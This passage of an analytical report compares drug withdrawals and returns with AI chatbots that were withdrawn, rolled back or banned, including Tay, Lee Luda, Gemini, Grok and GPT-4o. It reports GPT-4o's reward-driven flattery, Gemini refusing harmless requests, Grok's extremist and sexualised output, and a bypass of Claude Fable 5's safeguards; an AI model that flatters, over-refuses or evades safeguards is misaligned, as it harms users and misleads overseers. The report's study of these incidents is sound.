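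The FDA let a trial of natalizumab (Tysabri) resume in February 2006. In March its outside advisers voted unanimously to recommend returning the drug to the market, according to California Healthline's *FDA Approves Restricted Return of Tysabri*, which also says it was about twice as effective as the available drugs at preventing relapses. The FDA allowed sales again on 5 June, for patients whom other treatments had failed or harmed. They had to take it without other drugs that affect the immune system, because the combination might raise the risk.

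This case is unusual by the standard of an earned return because there was no remedy to test, although the cause of the harm was known and the review was careful and mostly independent. The FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* told patients that no one could predict who would get PML and that it had no known prevention or treatment. FDAnews (2006) reported that an official acknowledged more patients would die and called the decision "one of the very rare cases" of its kind.

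The review had measured the risk, and the FDA decided that some patients had good reason to accept it. This wasn't a waited-out return, since attention had not faded and the FDA did not claim the danger had passed. The five-part test doesn't cover this kind of return, which seems defensible when the people who bear the risk are the ones who benefit and they know how large the risk is.

### Compulsory monitoring after the return

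Natalizumab came back with a monitoring programme called TOUCH, which its maker and distributor run and the FDA oversees. According to the FDA's *TYSABRI® Risk Minimization Action Plan*, only registered doctors may prescribe the drug, only registered pharmacies may dispense it and only registered centres may infuse it. Each patient signs a form acknowledging the risk of PML.

Before every infusion, staff go through a checklist with the patient and send it to Biogen Idec within a day. The doctor examines the patient three and six months after the first infusion and every six months after that, and must decide each time whether to continue treatment. The company has 15 days to report a confirmed case of PML to the FDA. It also had to report on how well the programme was working, every three months at first and later once a year.

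In 2006 no one knew which patients were at risk, so the programme could not prevent infections. It was meant to detect infections early and count them. The count has proved very useful, partly because the early figures were misleading. In 2009, three years after the drug returned, the cumulative rate was 0.27 cases per 1,000 patients, about a quarter of the review's estimate. By 2015 it was 2.2 per 1,000, according to Practical Neurology's *Update on Risk of PML Infection Associated with Tysabri* (2024).

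The drug had not changed, but its danger grows with the length of treatment, particularly after two years, and many of the patients in 2009 had probably not taken it for that long. Anyone who judged the return by its first three years would have thought the drug about eight times safer than it proved to be.

The rate stopped rising in 2016. By August 2023 there had been 246 confirmed cases among 116,752 American patients, or 2.1 per 1,000. That is twice the 2006 estimate, though within its margin of error. Researchers at Biogen and a software company reported these figures and credit better patient selection for the levelling off. Biogen has an interest in that conclusion, but cases of a disease this severe are hard to overlook.

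Researchers found a marker for the risk, which made it possible to select patients. In January 2012 the FDA (2012) announced that patients who test positive for antibodies to the virus are at higher risk of PML. *Monoclonal Antibodies in the Treatment of Relapsing Multiple Sclerosis* puts the risk at 0.07 per 1,000 for patients without the antibodies. For patients with them, it is 17 per 1,000 over six years, or 27 if they had earlier taken drugs that suppress the immune system. The average of 2.1 per 1,000 describes hardly anyone, because it combines a large group for whom the drug is fairly safe with a smaller group at much higher risk.

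TOUCH was slow to use this. *The TOUCH program and natalizumab* criticises the programme because doctors did not have to report antibody results to the company or tell the patient, and some never ordered the test. TOUCH collected a lot of information on every patient but did not require antibody results, which were the best predictor of the risk. Its summary also sets no infection rate at which sales would stop again. A committee of the two companies reviews the safety data and decides whether anything needs correcting.

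Monitoring now extends beyond the original product. In 2026 the FDA was still requiring Sandoz, which makes a near-copy of natalizumab, to assess its own risk programme. Twenty years of checklists is a heavy burden for a drug with a risk of 2 in 1,000, but without them doctors might still be relying on the risk estimate from 2006.

### Alosetron, rofecoxib and Elevidys

Alosetron, sold as Lotronex, treats irritable bowel syndrome. Its maker withdrew it in November 2000 after some patients suffered a loss of blood supply to the bowel or a perforated bowel. Patients whom nothing else had helped campaigned for its return, and in 2002 the FDA allowed it back, but only for women with severe symptoms that other treatments had not relieved. Bindel and Seifert describe the new approval as limited to women, but the new restriction to severe cases was more important.

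The case for bringing back alosetron was weaker than the case for natalizumab. Irritable bowel syndrome can ruin someone's life, but it doesn't destroy nerves, as multiple sclerosis does. Doctors could use the severity of symptoms to identify the patients with the most to gain from alosetron, but not those it was likely to harm. The restrictions reduced the total number of injuries mostly by reducing the number of patients. Organised patients seem to have made a real difference to the drug's return, as AIDS patients had to drug approvals a decade earlier.

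The evidence of risk was much better for rofecoxib, the painkiller Merck sold as Vioxx, than for either of these drugs. In a randomised trial, patients taking it had about 15 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 1,000 people a year, compared with 8 for patients taking a placebo. Merck withdrew it worldwide in September 2004. The following February, the FDA's outside advisers voted 17 to 15 that it could be sold again.

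Merck never brought Vioxx back. Arthritis patients had plenty of other painkillers, so Merck would have had to win over doctors who had just switched their patients to something else. Merck was also facing thousands of lawsuits, and in 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of them. Selling the drug again would have exposed the company to new claims. Outsiders can't tell how much the lawsuits mattered compared with the poor sales prospects. The advisers' vote had little effect because a regulator can allow a product to return but usually can't make the company sell it.

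Liability can cause a long suspension that the actual danger doesn't justify. Doxylamine's maker stopped selling it because of lawsuits about a harm that the drug didn't cause, and pregnant women in the United States went without it for 30 years.

The most recent case is Elevidys, Sarepta Therapeutics' gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that gradually destroys boys' muscles. By June 2025 two teenagers who could no longer walk had died of liver failure after receiving it, and Sarepta had stopped supplying it for such patients. In July the company disclosed a third death, of a man in a trial of a related therapy. On 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused, saying it would keep supplying boys who could still walk, but agreed three days later. Shipments stopped on 22 July.

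The pause lasted about a week. On 28 July the FDA said Sarepta could resume shipments for boys who can walk, after concluding that the treatment had not caused the death of an eight-year-old in Brazil. Patients who can't walk remained excluded.

A week was long enough to establish whether a boy who could walk had died because of the treatment, but far too short to develop and test a remedy for liver failure, which neither side claimed to have done. If that question was the FDA's main reason for extending the pause to boys like him, a week may have been about right. However, the evidence for treating the two groups differently was weak because it rested on very few deaths. Families also couldn't reverse a decision to go ahead, because a patient receives the treatment only once.

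### What separated the drugs that came back

The table compares the four best-known cases:

| Drug | Time off the market | Alternatives for patients | Who could have it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natalizumab | 15 months | Drugs about half as effective | MS patients whom other drugs had failed or harmed |
| Alosetron | About 18 months | Treatments that did not help everyone | Women with severe symptoms |
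| Rofecoxib | Permanent | Many other painkillers | Nobody |
| Elevidys | About a week | No other gene therapy | Boys who can walk |

The lack of an alternative best fits the pattern of which drugs returned. Bindel and Seifert similarly say of withdrawals in general that one rare but serious side effect can make a drug replaceable when the condition is common and has many treatments, whereas doctors accept greater dangers in drugs for deadly diseases. Patients without an alternative also have the strongest reason to campaign for a drug's return.

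An estimate of the risk helped natalizumab return, because advisers and patients could weigh it against the benefit. Merck had an even better estimate for rofecoxib, but the drug did not return. Measuring the risk probably helps only when somebody is willing to accept a risk of that size.

Being able to identify the patients at risk mattered less at the time of a drug's return than one might expect. Natalizumab returned six years before its antibody test arrived. For Elevidys, doctors already had a crude marker, the ability to walk, and it did determine who could receive the treatment. A marker found later can still make a return much safer, as it did for natalizumab, but only if someone keeps collecting data.

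Liability may affect whether a drug returns partly through consent. Natalizumab patients sign a form acknowledging that the drug could give them a fatal brain infection, which makes it harder to argue later that nobody warned them. Many people who sued Merck made that argument. Four cases, all of them famous, are not enough to show how much each of these factors contributed.

### Where the comparison with AI weakens

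The procedure of a clinical hold would transfer to AI fairly easily, though the statistics are harder to apply. A regulator could send a developer a list of deficiencies, refuse to consider an incomplete answer, and decide within a fixed time while the system stays off.

A drug stays the same after approval, so 17 years of data on natalizumab, from the 2006 review to 2023, could refine a single estimate. A developer can change an AI system overnight, and each change makes earlier measurements less reliable. For example, Waymo's record on freeways before its software update in the summer of 2026 is weak evidence of how the updated cars handle a closed lane. But AI developers can also remove a fault, which a drug company can't do, so they have less excuse for bringing a system back with a known fault and a warning.

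Drug harms are also easier to count than many harms from AI, because each patient is one unit and somebody records the doses. PML is so rare in people with healthy immune systems that doctors could blame natalizumab for almost every case in patients taking it. Heart attacks are common, so it took a randomised trial to show that rofecoxib caused some of them. Many harms from AI are also hard to attribute. Someone who makes a bad decision after asking a chatbot for advice might have made it anyway, and it's unclear whether to count users, conversations or individual answers. Harms from self-driving cars are easier to count, because crashes are visible and companies know how far their cars have driven.

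The argument for natalizumab's return was that informed people may accept a known danger for their own benefit. The patients who risk PML are the ones whose MS improves, and they can refuse the drug. This argument doesn't cover AI systems that mainly endanger bystanders, such as robotaxis, because a pedestrian doesn't benefit from the robotaxi and hasn't agreed to the risk.

Finally, AI failures can spread from one user to the next, whereas one patient's infection doesn't make another's more likely. Copies of a model share the same faults, and a user who finds a way around its safeguards can tell everyone else, so the failure rate per user can jump within a day. The natalizumab method doesn't work for failures that could harm thousands of people at once, because no one could estimate the drug's risk until three patients had fallen ill. The evidence for restarting a system that could fail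 this way would have to come from tests, before any such failure had happened.

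## Chatbots that their makers withdrew or rolled back

In most countries, a company can release a chatbot without the kind of agency approval that the FDA gives drugs, and it can change the chatbot or switch it off within hours. The table lists the best-known cases in which a company did either without a government order.

| System | Off | Back | Cause the maker gave | Remedy | Who checked it | Same fault afterwards |
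|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay (Microsoft) | 24 March 2016 | 30 March 2016 by accident, then never | Users taught it abuse | Unfinished | Nobody | Back too briefly to tell |
| Lee Luda (Scatter Lab) | 12 January 2021 | 27 October 2022 | Offensive replies, misuse of private chats | New model, new data rules | Regulator investigated the data, company tested the replies | None reported |
| Galactica demo (Meta) | 17 November 2022 | Never | Risk of misleading people | None | Nobody | Does not apply |
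| Gemini's images of people (Google) | 22 February 2024 | In stages from 28 August 2024 | Badly tuned diversity, excess caution | New image model, more tests | Google | None on that scale |
| GPT-4o update (OpenAI) | 28 April 2025 | Never | New training signals | Older version | OpenAI | Milder flattery |
| Grok's altered instructions (xAI) | May 2025 | Grok itself stayed on | Unauthorised change | Published instructions, reviews | xAI, partly the public | Similar failure in July |
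| Grok's text replies on X (xAI) | 8 July 2025 | Within days | Outdated code | Code removed | xAI | Other offensive output |
| GPT-4o itself (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025, then 13 February 2026 | By 12 August 2025, then not again | Newer models replaced it | None before the August return | Nobody | Reports of harm continued |
| Character.AI's open-ended chat for under-18s | 25 November 2025 | Not so far | Concern for teenagers | Age checks, other features | The company | Hard to detect |

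Almost all of this information comes from the companies. When a robotaxi enters a closed road, there are witnesses and a report to a regulator, but often only one user sees a chatbot's bad answer, and that user may not recognise it as bad. Users are especially unlikely to complain about flattery. The last column therefore records only what users noticed and made public, so "none reported" is weak evidence that a fault has gone.

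Outsiders often can't go back and test a chatbot version that was withdrawn. OpenAI offers developers fixed copies of some models, but *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that the newest fixed copy of GPT-4o dates from November 2024. A researcher would therefore have no copy of the April 2025 update or of the version that replaced it.

### Two pauses that became permanent

Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated a teenage girl and learned from its conversations, on 23 March 2016. Within a day users had taught it to deny the Holocaust and abuse women, and Microsoft took it offline. Peter Lee, a Microsoft executive, set a vague condition for restarting it, writing that Tay would return only once the company was confident that it could better anticipate malicious users.

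Tay came back online on 30 March. Meyer (2016), in *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously*, describes it as stuck in a loop, posting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second to more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft said that it had activated the bot by accident during testing and that Tay "remains offline while we make adjustments", according to The Independent's *TayTweets*, but the bot never returned. The accident shows that a restart condition is of little use if an engineer can put the system live by mistake, though it is weak evidence about whether the repair would have worked.

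Meta took down the public demo of Galactica, a language model trained on 48 million scientific papers, after three days in November 2022. Vice reported that scientists had found it inventing papers and attributing them to real authors, and that searches for "racism" or "AIDS" returned nothing. Meta said it had "paused the demo for now" and named no condition for its return.

A year later Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president for AI research, told VentureBeat that the company had taken the demo down so that nobody would be misled into using it. She also said that Galactica made things up less than other models did. If she was right, the withdrawal did little to protect the public from invented facts. ChatGPT, which also made things up, was released by OpenAI two weeks after the withdrawal and had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months.

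Meta's pause of Galactica covered only the website. Snoswell and Burgess (2022) noted in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* that anyone could still use the model's code. Meta made researchers apply for access to its next model, Llama, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said this was because of the reaction to Galactica. Somebody leaked Llama's files within about a week. Closing a website doesn't let a developer switch off copies of a model on other people's computers.

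### Lee Luda's 21 months offline

Lee Luda (also spelled Iruda) was a South Korean chatbot that talked like a 20-year-old student. The start-up Scatter Lab launched it on 23 December 2020 and suspended it on 12 January 2021, after it made offensive remarks about women and lesbians. Users of another Scatter Lab app had also discovered that the company had trained Luda on their private messages.

The company had tested Luda on some 2,000 people for about six months and banned the hateful words that came up. In *Lee Lu-da 2.0* (Chea, 2021), the company's chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, said that 820,000 people then talked to it and many found other ways to provoke it. A small trial with mostly well-meaning users is a poor guide to how a chatbot will respond to a large public, some of whom want it to fail.

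South Korea's privacy commission investigated the data for about 100 days. It found eight violations and fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $90,000), according to Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. The company had trained Luda on 9.4 billion sentences from about 600,000 people without removing or encrypting their names, phone numbers and addresses. Luda picked its answers from about 100 million sentences that women in their twenties had written.

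Scatter Lab could not restore an older version of Luda because every version used the same data. Koo reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* that, three days after the suspension, the company decided to destroy both the database and the model once the investigations were over. The new Luda composes its own sentences, so it no longer repeats a stranger's message word for word. Scatter Lab also replaced identifying details in the training data and added a system that detects and penalises abusive users.

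Scatter Lab brought Luda back in stages. Luda 2.0 was in an open trial by August 2022, when the company presented an ethics checklist at a government forum, according to Cha's *The Homework Left by 'Iruda'*. Lee's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* reported that before the full launch in October, the company checked a random sample of replies and judged 99.56 percent safe, against a target of 99 percent.

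Scatter Lab is ahead of the other companies in the table because it has a target and published the result. But a user who received 300 replies at that rate would have a 73 percent chance of getting at least one that was unsafe. There is also some reason to doubt the company's word. In August 2021, Kim was still saying that Scatter Lab had removed identifying details "very strictly" from the first Luda's database, a little over three months after the commission had found that the company trained the model on names and addresses. Kim and the commission may have been referring to different sets of data.

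Luda's return was at least partly justified, because the fix addressed the cause and a regulator had established what was wrong with the data. However, there is no record of anyone outside the company testing the chatbot's replies. Luda 2.0 was still Scatter Lab's main product in November 2023, according to Asia Economy's *Friendly Art Major Oppa and Counseling... Scatter Lab Creates 'Best Friend' AI*. In June 2025, in a case over the old chatbot's data, a Seoul court awarded affected users between 100,000 and 400,000 won each, and Scatter Lab appealed, according to *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (Lee, 2025).

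### Gemini and Grok

In February 2024 Google's chatbot Gemini drew historical figures with implausible ethnicities and refused some harmless requests. Google stopped it from generating images of people on 22 February, three weeks after launching the feature. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) announced that the pause would last while Google improved the feature's accuracy. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* reports the two causes he gave. Google had tuned the model to show a range of people without allowing for cases where a range would be wrong, and the model had become far more cautious than intended.

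Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, said in February that he hoped to have the feature back within a couple of weeks, but it took six months. Google restored it with a new image model, first for paying customers writing in English, and barred realistic pictures of identifiable people and of children. In its announcement, Google mentioned better tests but gave no failure rates. Anyone with access could retry the prompts that had gone wrong, though, so a recurrence would have been much easier to spot than flattery in private conversations.

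Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. In May 2025 it began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI said somebody had changed Grok's standing instructions without permission. The company reversed the change, published the instructions, promised that no employee could alter them without a review, and set up 24-hour monitoring.

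Eight weeks later, Grok was praising Hitler. xAI stopped its text replies on 8 July and apologised four days later. It blamed outdated code, live for 16 hours, containing instructions for Grok not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the posts it answered. Both times, a bad change to Grok's instructions went live before anyone at xAI caught it, which the May remedies were supposed to prevent. Publishing the instructions didn't help much if the fault lay in code that outsiders couldn't see. xAI gave different causes for the two incidents, so strictly the second was not a recurrence. In 2026, several governments blocked Grok over sexualised images.

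### The update that made GPT-4o flatter people

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

In one stage of training, several reward signals score the model's replies, and high-scoring replies become more likely. The weight of each signal matters as much as the signal itself. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used its memory of the user, and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

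A model can learn to flatter users even if nobody intends to reward flattery. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main training signal and 4 from users, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 90 percent of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the honest reply scores higher overall, 7.6 to 6.3. If the main signal's weight falls to 60 percent, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.2 to 6.4.

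The update generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests the company required before a release measured sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly dealt with malicious users. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Their approval should have counted for little, because the company had just trained the model partly on what users like.

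Some expert staff who tried the model before its release said that it "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company gave more weight to users' reactions than to its staff's unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, drawing on the New York Times, says that an internal team did warn about sycophancy and that managers overrode the team because they prioritised engagement. The right remedy depends on whether this account is correct. A new test helps if nobody recognised the fault, but if managers knew about it and released the update anyway, they could ignore a new test too.

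On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first public explanation, said the company was still testing further fixes. OpenAI could therefore remove the update before it understood exactly which change had caused the trouble, which neither Uber nor Cruise could do with a car.

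It then promised several changes to how it releases models:

- Faults such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can block a launch, even if the evidence is a tester's impression and the figures look good.
- The tests before a release include sycophancy.
- Volunteers may try some updates early and report problems.
- OpenAI announces small updates too, along with their known limitations.

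The first change matters more than the other three because it addresses the decision that went wrong. But OpenAI did not say how much unease among testers is enough to stop a launch, and the people who want to release the model still decide whether to launch it. No outsider checked whether the new process worked.

OpenAI's rollback removed the extra sycophancy that had appeared four days earlier, but not the model's underlying tendency towards it. The Decoder reports that the older version remained sycophantic, and that researchers consider GPT-4o particularly prone to the problem.

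### How users brought GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) notes in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that users got no transition period. One aim was to spare them a confusing menu of models. Safety may have been another, since OpenAI had recently admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise delusion or emotional dependency. The Decoder treats the removal as a first attempt to get rid of a harmful model.

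Users protested as soon as OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, describes complaints flooding an online question session with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman agreed on 8 August to bring the model back for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August every paying user had it again. The model returned without any repairs. Public attention brought it back, so this was not a case of waiting for attention to fade, at least in the usual sense.

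The protest was loud, but it may have involved few people. For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) collected 1,482 English-language #Keep4o posts from those days, which came from only 381 accounts. About 27 percent of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion or friend, and 13 percent described depending on it for work. Many posters objected mainly to having no choice. Lai argues that this lack of choice turned private grievances into a collective protest, but posts from nine days can show only that the two occurred together.

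A few hundred accounts were a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI probably restored GPT-4o so quickly because the people complaining were paying customers and because bringing it back was easy. The company was still running the model for outside developers and only had to add it back to ChatGPT's model menu.

Wu recounts that in September OpenAI began switching sensitive or emotional conversations to other models, even when the user had picked GPT-4o. This safeguard, introduced seven weeks after the model's return, limited the danger somewhat. In October Altman called GPT-4o a model "some users really love" that was also harming some users, and promised that paying adults would keep it.

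On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. This gave users 15 days' notice, although Altman had promised "plenty of notice" in August. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day and that newer models had become warmer and easier to customise. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, gives another reason, which is that OpenAI officials had said in meetings that they struggled to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm. That month a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and a killing involving ChatGPT users.

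Only paying users could choose the model, so 0.1 percent is too low a measure of how much people wanted it. If one user in twenty paid, 2 percent of those who could choose it did. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, and Wu counted 61,846 original #Keep4o posts on X between August and March. This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. Engadget's *OpenAI has officially retired the controversial GPT-4o model* confirms that the model was retired on the announced date. OpenAI let business customers keep it in their own customised chatbots, but only until 3 April.

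Several things had changed since August, and it's hard to say which mattered most. Users had some warning and a closer substitute, most had stopped using the model, and the lawsuits had made it more expensive to keep. The substitute fits the pattern among withdrawn drugs, which tended to stay off the market when patients could replace them. Wu objects that a newer version doesn't replace an older one for someone who has built habits around it, which may explain why the protest continued after the model was withdrawn.

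The August return can be defended, like natalizumab's, on the grounds that most of those who ran the risk wanted the product, but GPT-4o's users were less able to judge that risk. Some of them say it helped them a great deal. One man told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide, and a former therapist feared that its removal could lead to deaths. But natalizumab patients knew their risk was roughly 1 in 1,000 and saw a doctor regularly. Nobody had measured the risk of GPT-4o, and a delusional person is badly placed to consent to using a chatbot that encourages the delusion. The support group that has collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions says most involve GPT-4o, but the risk can't be calculated without knowing how many similar people used it unharmed.

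### Character.AI's bar on teenagers

Character.AI offered conversations with invented characters, and many teenagers used it. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of the characters, and other families later sued too. A year after the first lawsuit, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November 2025. Until then they could chat for at most two hours a day. They could still use other features, such as making videos and stories.

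No court or regulator had ordered the company to bar teenagers, but the decision was voluntary only in a loose sense. The company was facing lawsuits and questions from regulators, and in January 2026 it and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle several of the families' cases. The pressure also differed from what OpenAI faced in August 2025, because the users who missed their characters were teenagers with little say, while the parents and officials who wanted the bar had lawyers. Whether the bar kept teenagers out depended on the age checks, and a teenager who passed as an adult would not have reported the failure.

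Character.AI imposed the restriction itself, so it can probably lift it. A company's restriction on itself can also end when the company is sold, unless a court or a contract binds the buyer.

### Does an older version make a suspension last?

Rollbacks plausibly last because the company has an older version it can restore cheaply. In the earlier worked example, each week of waiting costs the company money, and a rollback removes most of that cost. The April update to GPT-4o fits this explanation well, since it never came back and there was no movement to restore it.

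Grok fits this pattern less well. In May 2025, xAI quickly and easily reversed the change to Grok's instructions, but another bad set of instructions went live within two months. An easy rollback may weaken the incentive to find out how the fault got through, because the embarrassment ends once the old version is running. OpenAI did investigate after its rollback, but it had hundreds of millions of users and was under pressure from them to explain why its chatbot had started flattering people.

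A suspension can also last longer when the old version is hard to restore. Scatter Lab received letters from users who missed Luda, and one wrote that it had wished them a happy birthday when their own parents hadn't. Their attachment sounds much like that of GPT-4o's users, but they waited 21 months for a different model because the company had decided to destroy the old one and had to build its successor. OpenAI still had GPT-4o running and restored it within days.

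Keeping an older version available therefore helps a developer keep a faulty new version offline, but it also makes it easier to reverse a withdrawal of the older version. Deleting the withdrawn model would prevent its return, but would also stop researchers from studying what went wrong. A developer might do better to keep a copy for research and let someone other than the managers who hear from unhappy subscribers decide whether to restore it.

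## AI models suspended by government order

A company that switches off its own chatbot usually decides when to switch it back on, but after a government order it has to satisfy the government, which may want a repair, a promise or something that has little to do with the incident. Since 2023, governments have stopped the use or download of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Grok and two of Anthropic's Claude models, all of which came back within eleven weeks.

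| | Italy: ChatGPT | South Korea: DeepSeek | Indonesia and Malaysia: Grok | United States: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 31 March to 28 April 2023 | 15 February to 28 April 2025 | From 10 and 11 January 2026 to 1 February and 23 January | 12 June to 1 July 2026 |
| Law | Data protection | Data protection | Rules on online content | Export controls |
| Complaint | Unlawful use of personal data, after a leak | Users' data sent abroad without consent | Sexualised images of real people | A way around the model's safeguards |
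| Condition for return | Published list with a deadline | Compliance with Korean privacy law | Effective safeguards | A licence, then terms settled in talks |
| Evidence before the return | OpenAI's account of its changes | The regulator's investigation | Mainly the company's assurances | A government test, as reported by Anthropic |

### Italy's list for ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversations and some subscribers' payment details. Eleven days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, announced that OpenAI had to stop processing Italian users' data immediately, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reports that the stop was to last until the company complied with privacy law. The Garante used its power under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to limit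 data processing temporarily. DataGuidance's *Italy* (2023) lists the five GDPR articles the Garante cited, which cover, among other things, the legal grounds for using people's data, what a company must tell them and the protection of children.

In the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the regulator gave OpenAI until 30 April to carry out seven measures and said it would suspend the ban from the day OpenAI had done so. According to the Garante's press release, *ChatGPT* (2023), the measures concerned what OpenAI told people about its use of their data, their rights over that data and the legal basis for processing it. A stronger age check and a publicity campaign had later deadlines.

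ChatGPT was back in Italy on 28 April, two days early, Blitz Quotidiano reported. OpenAI had expanded its privacy policy, made it available before sign-up and added an online form for opting out of data processing, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. OpenAI applied these changes across Europe.

The conditions for returning were much clearer to OpenAI and the public than they were in Cruise's case, but they had little to do with the leak. OpenAI had already fixed the fault that caused it, and none of the measures required the company to explain how the leak had happened or show that another was unlikely. The leak had drawn the attention of the regulator, which then found other problems with the service. The measures only partly addressed those problems. People could object to the use of their data from then on, but OpenAI didn't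 have to retrain the model, which had already learned from the disputed data.

The Garante kept investigating, and in November 2024, after 19 months, it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis and had not properly informed users, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). The regulator also said OpenAI had failed to report the leak.

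OpenAI appealed. The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The judge decided the case on jurisdiction alone. Ireland's regulator had become the lead authority for OpenAI under an EU rule that gives one country's regulator the main responsibility for a company, as *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026* explains. The court did not examine whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR, PPC Land reports. The court also set aside the information campaign, according to Wilson Sonsini's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026).

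The ruling concerned the fine and doesn't mean that the 2023 suspension was wrong. The suspension lasted until OpenAI met the published conditions, but three years after ChatGPT returned to Italy, no court had decided whether its training had been lawful.

### DeepSeek in South Korea

South Korea's remedy fitted the complaint better. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, launched its chatbot app there in January 2025. Italy restricted the company's use of Italian data at about the same time (Garante, 2026). On 15 February DeepSeek stopped new downloads in South Korea on the recommendation of the country's Personal Information Protection Commission, so this was an order only in a loose sense. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open, so the suspension slowed the app's growth but didn't protect its existing users.

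The commission spent the next ten weeks investigating. In April it reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without consent, and that the text users typed had gone to an affiliate of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek stopped sending the text on 10 April. It also published a privacy policy in Korean and let users keep their text out of training. The commission told DeepSeek to ensure that the text already sent was destroyed. Downloads resumed on 28 April.

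The regulator had traced the data itself, and the main remedy stopped the transfer that worried it most. The regulator also asked DeepSeek to report on the remaining corrections. It would have a much harder time confirming that the affiliate had deleted its copies, because it can't search servers in China.

### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

At the start of 2026, users of X were getting Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, so that they appeared undressed or nearly so. The harm was easy to see, so Indonesia and Malaysia acted within days. Indonesia blocked the chatbot on 10 January and Malaysia blocked it the next day. Malaysia's regulator had already demanded safeguards and thought the company's reply relied too much on users reporting abuse. It would not restore access until effective safeguards were in place.

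Within the week, X announced that Grok on its platform would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Malaysia restored access on 23 January. Indonesia followed on 1 February, after X sent the government a letter describing its measures. Indonesia called the return conditional and warned that it could block Grok again.

Both governments set a condition that addressed the harm, but neither seems to have published a test that Grok had to pass. Such a test would have been easy to run, since a few officials could have uploaded photographs of themselves. Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain did roughly this after X announced the new limits. Grok still often produced sexualised pictures of their colleagues, even when the reporters told it the person had not agreed. It may have behaved differently in Southeast Asia, but the result gives regulators good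 reason not to rely on a company's letter.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, an American AI developer, released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

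Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking, and Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the finding with White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else.

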